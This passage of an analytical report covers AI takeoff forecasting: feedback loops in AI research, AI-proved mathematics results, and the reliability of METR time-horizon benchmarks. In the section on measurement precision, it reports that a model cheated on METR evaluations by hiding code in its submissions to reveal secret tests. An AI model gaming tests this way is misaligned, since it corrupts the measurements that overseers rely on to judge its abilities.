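Eth and Davidson expect companies to shorten training runs. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. It could also improve an existing model without retraining it from scratch. Ord accepts that some cycles are very short, since an agent might rewrite its own scaffold in seconds. But he expects the gains from repeating such a narrow step to run out quickly unless the model also improves.

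Ord thinks it highly unlikely that cycle times can fall to zero. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate as machines take over from people, then settle into a fast but steady exponential, and finally level off. This would still be a takeoff in the sense used here. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up went no further, a decade of progress would fit into each year.

Cycle time also limits what anyone can learn from early measurements. Growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% in successive months would show that progress was accelerating, but not that it was heading for a singularity. Showing that would require knowing how far cycle times could fall. Ord therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report how long their cycles take, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

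### When AI improves only part of the work

Amdahl's law applies to the loop as well as to a single project. Suppose training a model has two steps that use equal amounts of computing, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if that step came to need no computing, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates until the other step accounts for most of the computing.

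They expect AI to help most with tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less with the overall design of a model. Easily checked tasks are also the easiest to turn into benchmarks. A rapid rise in benchmark scores could therefore come from a spurt of progress that is about to end, or from a feedback loop that improves AI's ability to do AI research and little else.

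Better AI can get past such a bottleneck only if it becomes more capable, not just more efficient. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes efficiency gains, which give a company more AI research from the same chips, from capability gains, which reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If a model cannot choose research questions, people would still have to choose them even if the company ran a thousand times as many copies. The simple model assumes that AI has already taken over every task, so it gives no estimate of how long automating the last few would take.

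### Davidson's three stages

In November 2026, Davidson used METR's assessment of Anthropic to reconsider how strong the loop is. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that people often run together. One is that full automation of AI research will come sooner, which Davidson thinks the evidence strongly supports. The other is that progress will keep accelerating after automation, for which Davidson sees moderate support. To judge the second, Davidson divides the loop into three stages:

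| Stage | Davidson's conclusion |
|---|---|
| More capable AI provides more research labour | Much stronger than Davidson had thought |
| More research labour adds to total research effort | Slightly stronger, but computing could still become a bottleneck |
| More research effort produces more capable AI | A bit stronger |

Anthropic seems to have gained a great deal of research labour from progress on the capabilities index that would once have taken about two years. Davidson had expected that much progress to add far less labour. This is evidence for the first stage, but it is only as reliable as the estimates of how much AI helps Anthropic's researchers.

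At the second stage, progress roughly doubled even though computing power for training grew no faster than before. Davidson takes this as evidence against the most extreme view, in which extra labour barely helps unless growth in computing speeds up too. In the earlier table, rules with and without a ceiling give nearly the same result for small increases in labour, so the doubling does not test the view Davidson finds more plausible, in which computing caps progress at several times today's pace.

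Even the evidence against the extreme view is weaker than it looks. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also increased its computing for experiments, labour and computing grew together, and the doubling is little evidence of what labour could do alone. Davidson first wrote, on 12 November, that the speed-up ruled out strong bottleneck views, but in the version of 18 November claimed only that it counts against the most extreme one.

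The third stage concerns progress made without AI's help. If part of the recent acceleration came from people finding better training methods, then each unit of research effort has been producing more than expected. Someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should therefore raise their estimate of this stage instead. The later version adds an exception for cases where hiring or computing for experiments also sped up. Tadepalli describes such a case, and it would weaken the argument for all three stages.

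Davidson concludes that the evidence favours accelerating progress but "could still go either way". He thinks forecasters at the AI Futures Project seem more confident after reading the same assessment. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) is closer to Davidson's view. It treats faster-than-exponential growth as possible in principle, but says nobody knows when bottlenecks would begin to slow it.

### Where the Georgetown workshop agreed

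The experts who met at Georgetown in July 2025 gave two opposing forecasts, but Toner and colleagues report a broad consensus among them that an intelligence explosion is possible and that governments should begin preparing for one. Participants also agreed that AI companies already used their best models to build the next ones, and most expected them to do so more. They worried that with further automation, people would understand less of the research and have less time to react to its results.

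They disagreed widely about how likely an explosion is and how it ranks among the risks from AI. Part of the dispute was about how much AI could improve after reaching parity. On some tasks, the best people may already be close to the limit of possible performance, so AI that matched them would have little room left to improve. On others, such as designing experiments or planning a company's strategy, nobody knew whether AI could become far better than any person. The same uncertainty applies to the simple model, because r falls as software approaches its limits and nobody knows where those limits are.

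The participants thought more evidence was worth collecting, even though each side could explain away much of it. Some observations would favour one account of research over another. If people keep having to take on new kinds of work as AI takes over their old work, they are likely to stay central to research. If companies assign more of their computing to experiments that AI designed, their managers probably trust its judgement about what to test. A company that replaced junior engineers with research scientists would be showing that it expected AI to take over engineering first. These signs appear only after companies have changed how they work, so they could come too late to warn of a rapid acceleration.

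### Experiments that could test the loop

The most direct way to measure the computing bottleneck is to vary labour and computing separately. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of each and comparing their progress. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure how well one can replace the other.

Such trials are expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues offer two cheaper versions. One replaces some of the human researchers with AI agents. The other is a survey of managers on how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

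The survey could reveal an extreme bottleneck, because managers would then report almost no benefit from extra researchers alone. But it could not detect a ceiling that only matters after a much larger increase in labour. Under the two rules in the earlier table, doubling labour raises the pace by 41% or 40%, and no manager could estimate the effect precisely enough to tell the rules apart. A useful trial would have to multiply labour by a hundred or more, which is impossible with people but may be practical with agents. The trial with AI labour is therefore more informative than the survey, and also closer to how research may be done in future.

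Such a trial would still miss methods that work only at scale. To look for those, researchers could search for improvements using small models and then test the best ones on much larger models. If the improvements often ranked differently on the larger models, small experiments would be a poor substitute for more chips. Few organisations could run the final tests, which would need about as much computing power as a leading company's training runs.

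Cunningham and colleagues also want a randomised trial of how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. This would measure the first of Davidson's stages without relying on staff surveys or counts of code. The size of the whole loop would still depend on how companies divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found some estimates for the first two, but no public data on the third.

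## Expert-level discovery outside AI research

AI has already passed human parity on many hard problems in mathematics, so mathematics is the best available example of what happens to a science afterwards. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems solved several problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and one that had been open since 1859. Most of these results are only weeks old, so it is too early to know their full effects, but the immediate effects have largely stayed within mathematics.

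### Benchmarks made of unsolved problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark from Epoch AI, had 50 unsolved problems at the end of July 2026. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, working mathematicians proposed the problems and a board of three other mathematicians reviewed the proposals. The problems fall into four tiers. Those in the lowest tier, "Moderately Interesting", are at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams have worked on each. A solution to a problem in the top tier, "Breakthrough", would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics.

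Each problem has its own program for checking answers, called a verifier. One problem was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. There are 2^446,224 ways to fill the grid, far too many to search. But checking a finished grid only requires comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, which a laptop can do in seconds.

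Epoch AI reports a running count of solved problems, not a percentage score. It adds a problem to the count after a verifier accepts a solution and a mathematician confirms it, then retires the problem because later models could have read the answer. A percentage would be hard to interpret, since Epoch guesses that between 10% and 40% of the problems have no solution that a verifier could accept. The verifiers can only check an object that somebody has found, so they cannot confirm that no such object exists.

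Deciding who solved a problem has sometimes been harder than checking the solution. On 12 August Epoch AI provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which an Anthropic researcher had attributed to three people and Claude. A day earlier it had credited people with solving an algebra problem, because one of the solvers said that nobody could clearly separate the human reasoning from the AI's. By September, people had solved several problems by directing AI step by step and would probably have failed without it, so Epoch added the label "human + AI". The number of problems "solved by AI" therefore depends partly on how solvers describe their work.

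The standard for what counts as a significant problem has also changed. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* announced in March that GPT-5.4 Pro had solved a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. In July, Epoch dropped the problem after deciding it had never been notable enough. Epoch may have been too generous at first, but people may also think less of a problem once AI has solved it.

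### Counting the failures

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten new results and said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call such announcements a numerator without a denominator.

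Their own benchmark has a fixed set of problems, so it can measure how often a model succeeds. Bloom, who catalogues problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose 68 open ones for their difficulty and interest. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs, whose core program checks every logical step. The model gets one attempt at each problem and can spend up to $300 on it.

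Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems and four other models solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, GPT-6 Astra eventually solved 5. The successful attempts cost between $47 and $1,384 each, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

The 3% score represents two solutions, from a run that cost roughly $20,000, and both go beyond what people had achieved. When Bloom chose the 68 problems, every mathematician who had tried them had failed. The same model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, but those problems, though very hard, have known answers. The 3% score may also be too low as a measure of mathematical ability, because writing a proof in Lean can take far more work than finding it. When an OpenAI model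 settled a famous Erdős problem about distances between points in the plane, its written proof was 18 pages long. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the written proof could cite.

### Three results from the autumn of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This would give the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value. In August an unreleased version of Claude tried and failed to prove the hypothesis, but it improved a longstanding bound on the share of zeros that lie on the line, as Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a full proof he had found with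 Claude.

According to Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, the work ran from 6 October to 16 November. The argument adapts Stepanov's method, which proves a similar statement for curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that vanish many times over at the same point, and nobody knew what "many times over" should mean for the ordinary whole numbers. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating this effect with a long chain of transformations called theta lifts. The written version ran past 250,000 pages, so he published only the Lean code, which is about 17 million lines long. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

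Volunteers needed a day to certify the proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that every step is valid. They checked the steps with several programs, written independently in different languages, in case one had a bug.

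The second result concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In March, *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback and colleagues, 2026) presented a Lean construction of a much simpler quantum theory, one whose particles do not interact, offered as a proof of concept. On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. That is half of a Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

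On 24 November OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers by the school method takes about n³ operations, so its exponent is 3. Decades of research had lowered the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. According to another article by Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, OpenAI had published a method with an exponent of 9/4 in October, and the November paper proved that no method can do better.

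### What the proofs changed

The largest immediate effect is in number theory. Thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and many of them are now theorems. Some remain unproven because they need the hypothesis for wider families of functions than the zeta function and the one related family that Alpöge's proof covers. The change is smaller outside number theory, since anyone who wanted to use the hypothesis could already assume it. For example, a fast test for prime numbers from 1976 was guaranteed to work only if a general version of the hypothesis held, but programmers could already use a randomised form whose errors are rare enough to ignore.

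AI also helps mathematicians check one another's work faster. On the day that Alpöge released his proof, a colleague of the mathematician Alessandro Masullo posted Masullo's 940-page draft proof, which was written without AI. An expert had been reading the draft for months. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within about eight hours, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

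Faster matrix multiplication has the most obvious potential to speed up AI development, because training a model consists largely of multiplying matrices. For 10,000-by-10,000 matrices, lowering the exponent from 3 to 2.25 means a thousand times fewer operations, ignoring constant factors. But if the new method's constant factor is a thousand times larger, it only breaks even at that size, and earlier record-holders had constants so large that nobody used them. The proof may therefore matter more to AI researchers as a theoretical limit than as a practical tool. The season's other famous problem, whether the Navier–Stokes equations for moving fluids can break down, has no clear practical value, according to The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*.

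Many people see these results mainly as a sign of what comes next. Columbia News' *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* describes the industry's expensive bet that a machine that can prove theorems will be able to reason more generally. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president about the pace of AI. Green (2026), in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, argues that mathematicians, perhaps more than other scientists, can see for themselves how fast AI is advancing. The *Open Letter to Paul Nurse* says that none of its signatories has significant involvement with AI companies, which answers the suspicion that such warnings are marketing.

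The letter is good evidence that AI's abilities in mathematics grew very quickly, but weaker evidence about other work. In November, when the Riemann proof appeared, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were among the strongest public models, and neither met Epoch's standard for an employee's work.

### Is solving problems the point of mathematics?

*A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published on 11 September, contains a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. They accept that AI can solve major problems but argue that AI companies are harming the field by pushing to use those problems as benchmarks. They see solving a problem as a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas. Other mathematicians would then spend years simplifying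 the argument until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists fear that if solutions arrive faster than anyone can absorb them, the ideas will never become part of mathematics and students will lose the problems they learn from.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026), also a Fields medallist, disagrees about the goal. Gowers thinks mathematicians fall along a spectrum. Some solve problems in order to understand, while others, including Gowers, seek understanding mainly in order to solve problems. Gowers does not want to tell the second group that their temperament is wrong, but agrees that the field is in crisis.

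Two more replies appear in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that mathematicians have always used theorems they have not fully understood, so a verified machine proof is just another tool. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees with the medallists about understanding but points out that universities spent decades rewarding people for the number of papers they produced.

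Nguyen is right that a theorem can be useful before anyone understands its proof. But the medallists' point still matters for takeoff, because it concerns what we can infer about the solver from a solution. When a person solved a famous problem, it was reasonable to infer that they could also invent concepts and choose a promising direction, as AI research requires. An AI system might solve such a problem by combining known techniques at a length no person could manage. In July Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results so far had applied known techniques. The Riemann proof may be the exception, given what Alpöge says about Claude's idea. But Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts can take a long time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one, and nobody can yet explain this proof from beginning to end.

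### Cheap checks and slow ones

*Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* quotes the journalist Kevin Roose, who wrote after OpenAI's ten results in August that almost nobody was considering that models might go through every discipline as they were going through mathematics. The main reason to doubt that they will is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, observes that where checking takes almost no time or effort, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that pass. In biomedicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

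GPT-6 Astra failed at most of the Erdős problems it tried, but the failures did no harm beyond their cost because Lean rejected every unfinished or faulty proof. With such a check, a system with a low success rate can still steadily produce correct theorems.

In an invented example, an AI system proposes 1,000 causes of a disease, of which 10 are real. A laboratory test detects 80% of the real causes but also gives a positive result for 5% of the others. The test gives 8 correct positives and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of its positives are right. A second, independent test with the same accuracy would leave about 6 real causes and 2 or 3 false ones, but it may take months more. Generating more candidates doesn't raise the share of positives that are right, and lowers it if the extra candidates are less likely to be real.

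Slow tests also produce less training data. A company can train a model on millions of proofs that a program has marked right or wrong, while a biologist may have only a few hundred results, some of them misleading.

Even in mathematics, only part of the checking is easy. A Lean check removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and decide whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The written argument can also differ from the one that Lean checked. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had its Navier–Stokes proof certified in Lean. In October, three researchers showed that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written one, according to Torres. The certificate still establishes the theorem, but a reader who wants to learn from the written proof has to check it separately.

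### Two findings that experiments confirmed

In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse described Robin, a system of AI agents (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*). FutureHouse asked it for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature, suggested helping cells at the back of the eye to clear away debris, and proposed drugs to test. People ran the experiments on cells in a dish, and Robin analysed the data and suggested the next round. The best candidate was ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months from conception to a submitted paper. These experiments used only cells, so it would take clinical trials to find out whether ripasudil helps patients.

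Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs, has gone further. The company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the protein that the drug blocks and to design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for formal safety studies after about 18 months. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 71 patients received the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the highest-dose group and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. Those two groups had only 18 and 17 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety, so a larger trial still needs to confirm the benefit.

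The project was about six years old when this trial was published. If a better AI system had done the first 18 months of work in an afternoon, the project would still have taken four and a half years, only a third faster. Chemists also had to make the molecules, and doctors had to recruit and monitor the patients. Autonomous Science Bench and similar tests omit this delay because they return recorded measurements immediately. An agent could therefore match chemists on such a test without making new drugs available much sooner.

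### Growth and the tasks that are hard to automate

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones make a similar argument about the whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). When machines take over a task, its product becomes cheap and people spend a smaller share of their money on it. This happened in farming and manufacturing. Spending and workers then move to whatever remains expensive, so growth increasingly depends on essential tasks that are hard to improve rather than on the tasks that machines do well.

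The strictest version of this argument assumes that no task can substitute for another, and applies Amdahl's law to the economy. If machines do a share β of the tasks at no cost and all workers move to the remaining tasks, output can rise to at most 1/(1 − β) times its old level. In practice, people can partly replace expensive things with cheaper ones, so the limits are looser. Still, superhuman mathematics at no cost would barely change total output, because proving theorems is a tiny share of the tasks.

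The reply is that β can rise, and the limit will keep rising with it if automated science keeps finding ways to automate more tasks. Suppose each round of progress automates half of the remaining tasks, taking β from 50% to 75% and then to 87.5%. The limit doubles with every round. At one round every 20 years, output could grow by about 3.5% a year, which would not look unusual. At one every five years, it could grow by 15% a year, several times faster than any rich country grows now. On this view, each bottleneck is temporary, and growth depends on how quickly science removes the next one.

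In Aghion, Jones and Jones's model, automating a constant share of the remaining tasks each year can produce steady growth, and growth can accelerate if machines take over the production of ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed the arguments on both sides in *Explosive growth from AI automation*. They found it plausible that growth would be about ten times as fast as today's if AI could broadly replace human labour, but did not think anyone should be highly confident of it.

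In drug development, the reply is stronger for some steps than for others. Robots could take over much of the laboratory work, and better software could find suitable patients sooner. The trial itself is harder to shorten, because patients have to be followed for the full length of the treatment. Researchers can sometimes replace a slow outcome, such as survival, with a quick one, such as a blood test, but someone must first wait for survival data at least once to show that the test predicts it. AI research is similarly limited by the computing power its experiments need, though a training run is much shorter than most clinical programmes. A shorter time from proposing a treatment to confirming that it works would therefore be better evidence of transformative AI in medicine than human parity at proposing treatments.

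## Forecasting takeoff from benchmark trends

Forecasters need a measure of AI ability that they can follow for several years to estimate when a takeoff might begin, but most benchmarks saturate too soon. METR's time horizon has no maximum score because it measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

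### From test results to hours

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures it.

METR first times people. It pays professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. For each task it takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs 1 hour and another needs 4, the task counts as a 2-hour task (√(1 × 4)). An AI agent then attempts each task six times. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write the curve is:

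Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and k sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of 1-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks. Its odds of success fall by a factor of 16, from 4:1 to 1:4, as the tasks get 16 times longer, so k is 1. The curve crosses 50% at 4 hours, which is the agent's time horizon and is four times its 80% horizon of 1 hour. For GPT-5, the 50% horizon was about 5.5 times the 80% horizon (2 hours 17 minutes versus 25 minutes), according to METR figures collected in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

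The four hours in a 4-hour horizon are the time people need for a task, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and an agent's chance of success varies from task to task. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire, so an employee who knew the code well might do a "4-hour" task much faster.

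### The trend up to November 2026

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and the growth has sped up. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) calculated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days. The doubling time was about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025.

The measured rate also depends on which tasks are used. In January 2026, METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that this lowered the estimated doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. At the new rate, the time horizon would grow 17-fold in a year instead of 10-fold.

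METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. This is slower than January's estimate, but the tasks have changed again, so the difference does not show that progress has slowed.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing coverage in MIT Technology Review, reports that the update includes tasks that should take people far longer than the earlier ones, and more open-ended tasks that need judgement. In one open-ended task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR researchers scored the designs. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

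The result of the design task is unclear. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, but METR also rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if a design can meet the bar without being good enough for METR to use. In that case, models have improved within a year but still contribute little to this part of METR's research.

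Judgement tasks are also harder to turn into a trend. METR only recently began using them widely. In September, METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 before its release on just five tasks, one of them based on a set of rated conceptual arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects it to remain difficult to establish trends on tasks that are hard to verify. Forecasters therefore have years of data on work that a program can check, but very little on the judgement that may determine whether AI can run a research project.

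### How precise are the horizons?

To find the task length at which an agent's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs enough tasks on which the agent succeeds about half the time, and it has few of these for the strongest models. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) counted about 230 tasks in the set METR used before November, none longer than 30 hours. The choice of tasks alone often made a time horizon estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

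METR could estimate Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon only roughly, at about 12 hours with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved 94% of tasks lasting 16 minutes to about an hour, so its 98% success rate on 82 tasks of under four minutes added almost no information, as *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out. Later models were even harder to measure, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

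*How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the most important range of lengths for an earlier group of models, so one or two extra successes could noticeably raise a model's horizon. Horizons also depend on the shape of the fitted curve. Failures on very easy tasks flatten a logistic curve. METR found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

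Cheating has made some results hard to interpret. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such attempts.

The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. Alexander Barry estimated that only about 5 of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had done them, and that the other times were estimates.

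*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much these errors matter. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed, whom METR's average leaves out, would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If every human time were double its true value, every horizon would also be doubled, and the growth rate would stay the same.

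An error in the human completion times that grows with task length would change the estimated growth rate of the horizons. For example, METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people. Their times would then be too short, which would understate the horizons of recent models more than those of older ones. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

More human testing would help with most of these problems, but it is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), by a writer at METR, estimates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than $1 million, not counting task design. The work also takes time, so models may saturate the new tasks before they are ready.

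### Benchmark tasks and real work

Even a precise horizon would apply only to the tasks in METR's set. Most of these are self-contained, with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it.

Horizons also vary by field. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) estimated that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning tasks. Computer-use horizons were growing at a similar rate, so they seemed to follow the same trend with a delay. Self-driving was improving much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year.

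The most direct comparison with real work comes from data that OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared these data with the horizons that benchmark scores would predict for the same models. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the real-work horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Naam also compared the real-work horizons with the benchmark frontier on 1 September, 26.7 hours, and got ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. These ratios imply that the companies' models could do only about 12 and 9 minutes of real work, respectively, at 80% reliability.

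Part of the gap may come from the method. Naam had to convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into time horizons at task lengths where METR's own measurements are unreliable. Naam discusses another objection, that some of the work people give to AI may be impossible. Impossible tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. In the invented example above, the agent's 80% horizon was 1 hour. If 15% of its tasks were impossible, it would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall (0.8/0.85), and its horizon would drop to 15 minutes. If more than 20% were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

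Whether the gap is growing matters more to a forecast than its size. If horizons on real work are 33 times shorter than on benchmarks but also double every 3.6 months, they are about five doublings behind, which would mostly just delay the forecast by 18 months. But Naam reports that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. If that continues, the delay will keep getting longer. Four months of data from one company cannot establish a trend, but the growth rate of real-work horizons is the most useful figure for others to publish.

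Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found acceleration on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much, which is another reason to expect a growing gap.

### Does ability have a unit?

A more basic objection is that nobody has a scale for measuring how fast AI is improving. An extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warming whether the day is cold or hot. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI ability has units that stay the same size in this way. A benchmark can usually show that one model is better than another, but not, as Lewis puts it, "how much or how many times better". A small increase in score could therefore be a large gain in ability, or the reverse.

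Time horizons are measured in hours, but an extra hour does not always represent the same gain in ability. If four successive models have horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours, progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings. METR counts doublings in its charts, which seems natural for data like these, but each doubling may not be equally hard.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of different lengths are for AI. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then rises steadily for longer tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A model that crossed the easy range would seem to have made a leap even if its ability had improved only slightly.

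Lewis's objection is less serious for forecasts about specific tasks. Anyone can check whether an AI system completed a month-long software project by 2028 without knowing how much better it is than its predecessor. But takeoff forecasts are about speed, and so is METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate assumes a point on a capabilities index represents about the same amount of progress in 2026 as in 2024. The simple growth model of the feedback loop defines software quality as the amount of research the same chips can do. Forecasters who start from benchmark scores have to convert them into amounts of research, and no benchmark provides a way to do that.

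### From a trend to a date

A forecast needs a target as well as a trend. Suppose AI could automate research once its horizon reached 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's work, and that the horizon is now 16 hours. Reaching the target takes about seven doublings. The date then depends mainly on the doubling time:

| Assumed growth | Time to reach 2,000 hours |
|---|---|
| Doubles every 210 days, the historical rate | 48 months |
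| Doubles every 3.6 months | 25 months |
| The first doubling takes 3.6 months, and each one after that takes 10% less time | 19 months |

The last row describes faster-than-exponential growth. One argument for expecting such growth eventually is that an AI system that could do any task a person can, however long, would have no finite time horizon. But the data provide little evidence about when this growth would begin or how quickly doubling times would shorten, and the forecast dates are sensitive to both.

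Measurement errors change the forecast date fairly little. If the true starting horizon were 8 or 32 hours, the date would move by only one doubling time, which is 3.6 months in the second row.

The choice of target makes a much bigger difference. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) doubts that many tasks are really a year long. A team can rarely divide a one-hour debugging task, because each step depends on the last, but a month-long project is easier to split, and a project that takes years almost always consists of smaller ones. In the extreme case, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could complete a project of any size, with some agents managing others. Lowering the target from 2,000 hours to 80 would bring the date in the second row forward by about 17 months.

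Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully. People on a large project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work precisely enough that nobody needs that understanding could take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would better show how much of a project has to happen in sequence.

### AI 2027

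The AI 2027 scenario, which Kokotajlo and others published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research and then advancing rapidly. In one of the methods behind its dates, the forecasters extended the trend in RE-Bench scores to estimate when AI would saturate the benchmark. They then added time for the differences between the benchmark and real work, such as larger codebases and projects where nobody supplies a score.

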